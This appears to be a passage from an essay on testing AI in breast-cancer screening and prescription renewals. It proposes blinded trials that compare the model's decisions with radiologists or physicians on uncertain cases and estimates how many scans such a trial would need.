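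*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* comes closer to comparing people and software on uncertain cases. It used 130,838 mammograms from 35,709 patients and included an arrangement that reversed the usual fallback by letting the AI make the final decision when a case was uncertain. Radiologists did better with AI than without it in every arrangement, and their sensitivity rose from 54.8 percent to as much as 83.9 percent. Because their sensitivity without AI was so low, the comparison is a poor guide to an established programme. The study also did not test a written procedure against the AI on uncertain cases.

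The Utah pilots do not yet test any of the three claims, because they have no comparison group of patients whose prescriptions came from physicians alone or from the AI alone.

### How to test the procedure on the cases it receives

A breast-screening trial could test the third claim without giving any woman less than ordinary care. It would use only uncertain scans and put each one through both the model and the human procedure, much as the Spanish trial put every scan through two processes:

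1. Researchers fix the trigger in advance. They also set the score at which the model would recall a woman if it had to decide an uncertain scan itself.
2. They record the model's decision on each uncertain scan. Radiologists follow the procedure without seeing it.
3. The programme recalls every woman whom either the model or the radiologists would recall.
4. Researchers count the cancers that each would have found alone, then follow all the women until their next screening to find those that both missed.

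The model and the radiologists should recall the same number of women, because otherwise one of them could find more cancers just by recalling more people. Angelova and colleagues handled the same problem by comparing judges with the points score at equal release rates. The researchers would also need to check the model's thresholds at each site beforehand, because when the Google software ran at 12 British sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that its threshold needed adjusting.

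Such a trial would be large. Suppose there are four cancers per 1,000 uncertain scans, with 20 percent of these cancers found only by the procedure and 12 percent only by the model. Researchers would need about 390 cancers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. That means about 97,500 uncertain scans, or roughly 230,000 women if the software marks scans as uncertain about as often as it did in PRAIM, which had twice as many women.

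The trial could also test how much the written steps contribute by randomly sending half of the uncertain scans to radiologists with strict written criteria and half to radiologists who use their own judgement. The criteria could be based on the instructions described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In that study, when human readers had cleared a woman but the software would have recalled her, two or three senior readers looked again, with guidance on which subtle changes should lead to a recall. Those readers saw the areas that the software had marked, but readers in the proposed trial should not see them.

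In Utah, a first step would take little extra work, because physicians already decide every request that the AI hands over. Doctronic could record what the AI would have decided if it could not hand the request over, and hide this from the physician. Where the two decisions differed, only the physician's would take effect, so nobody would see the result of the AI's. To compare the results fairly, the state would have to choose between the two decisions at random, and it could do this only for requests where an independent physician considered both safe.
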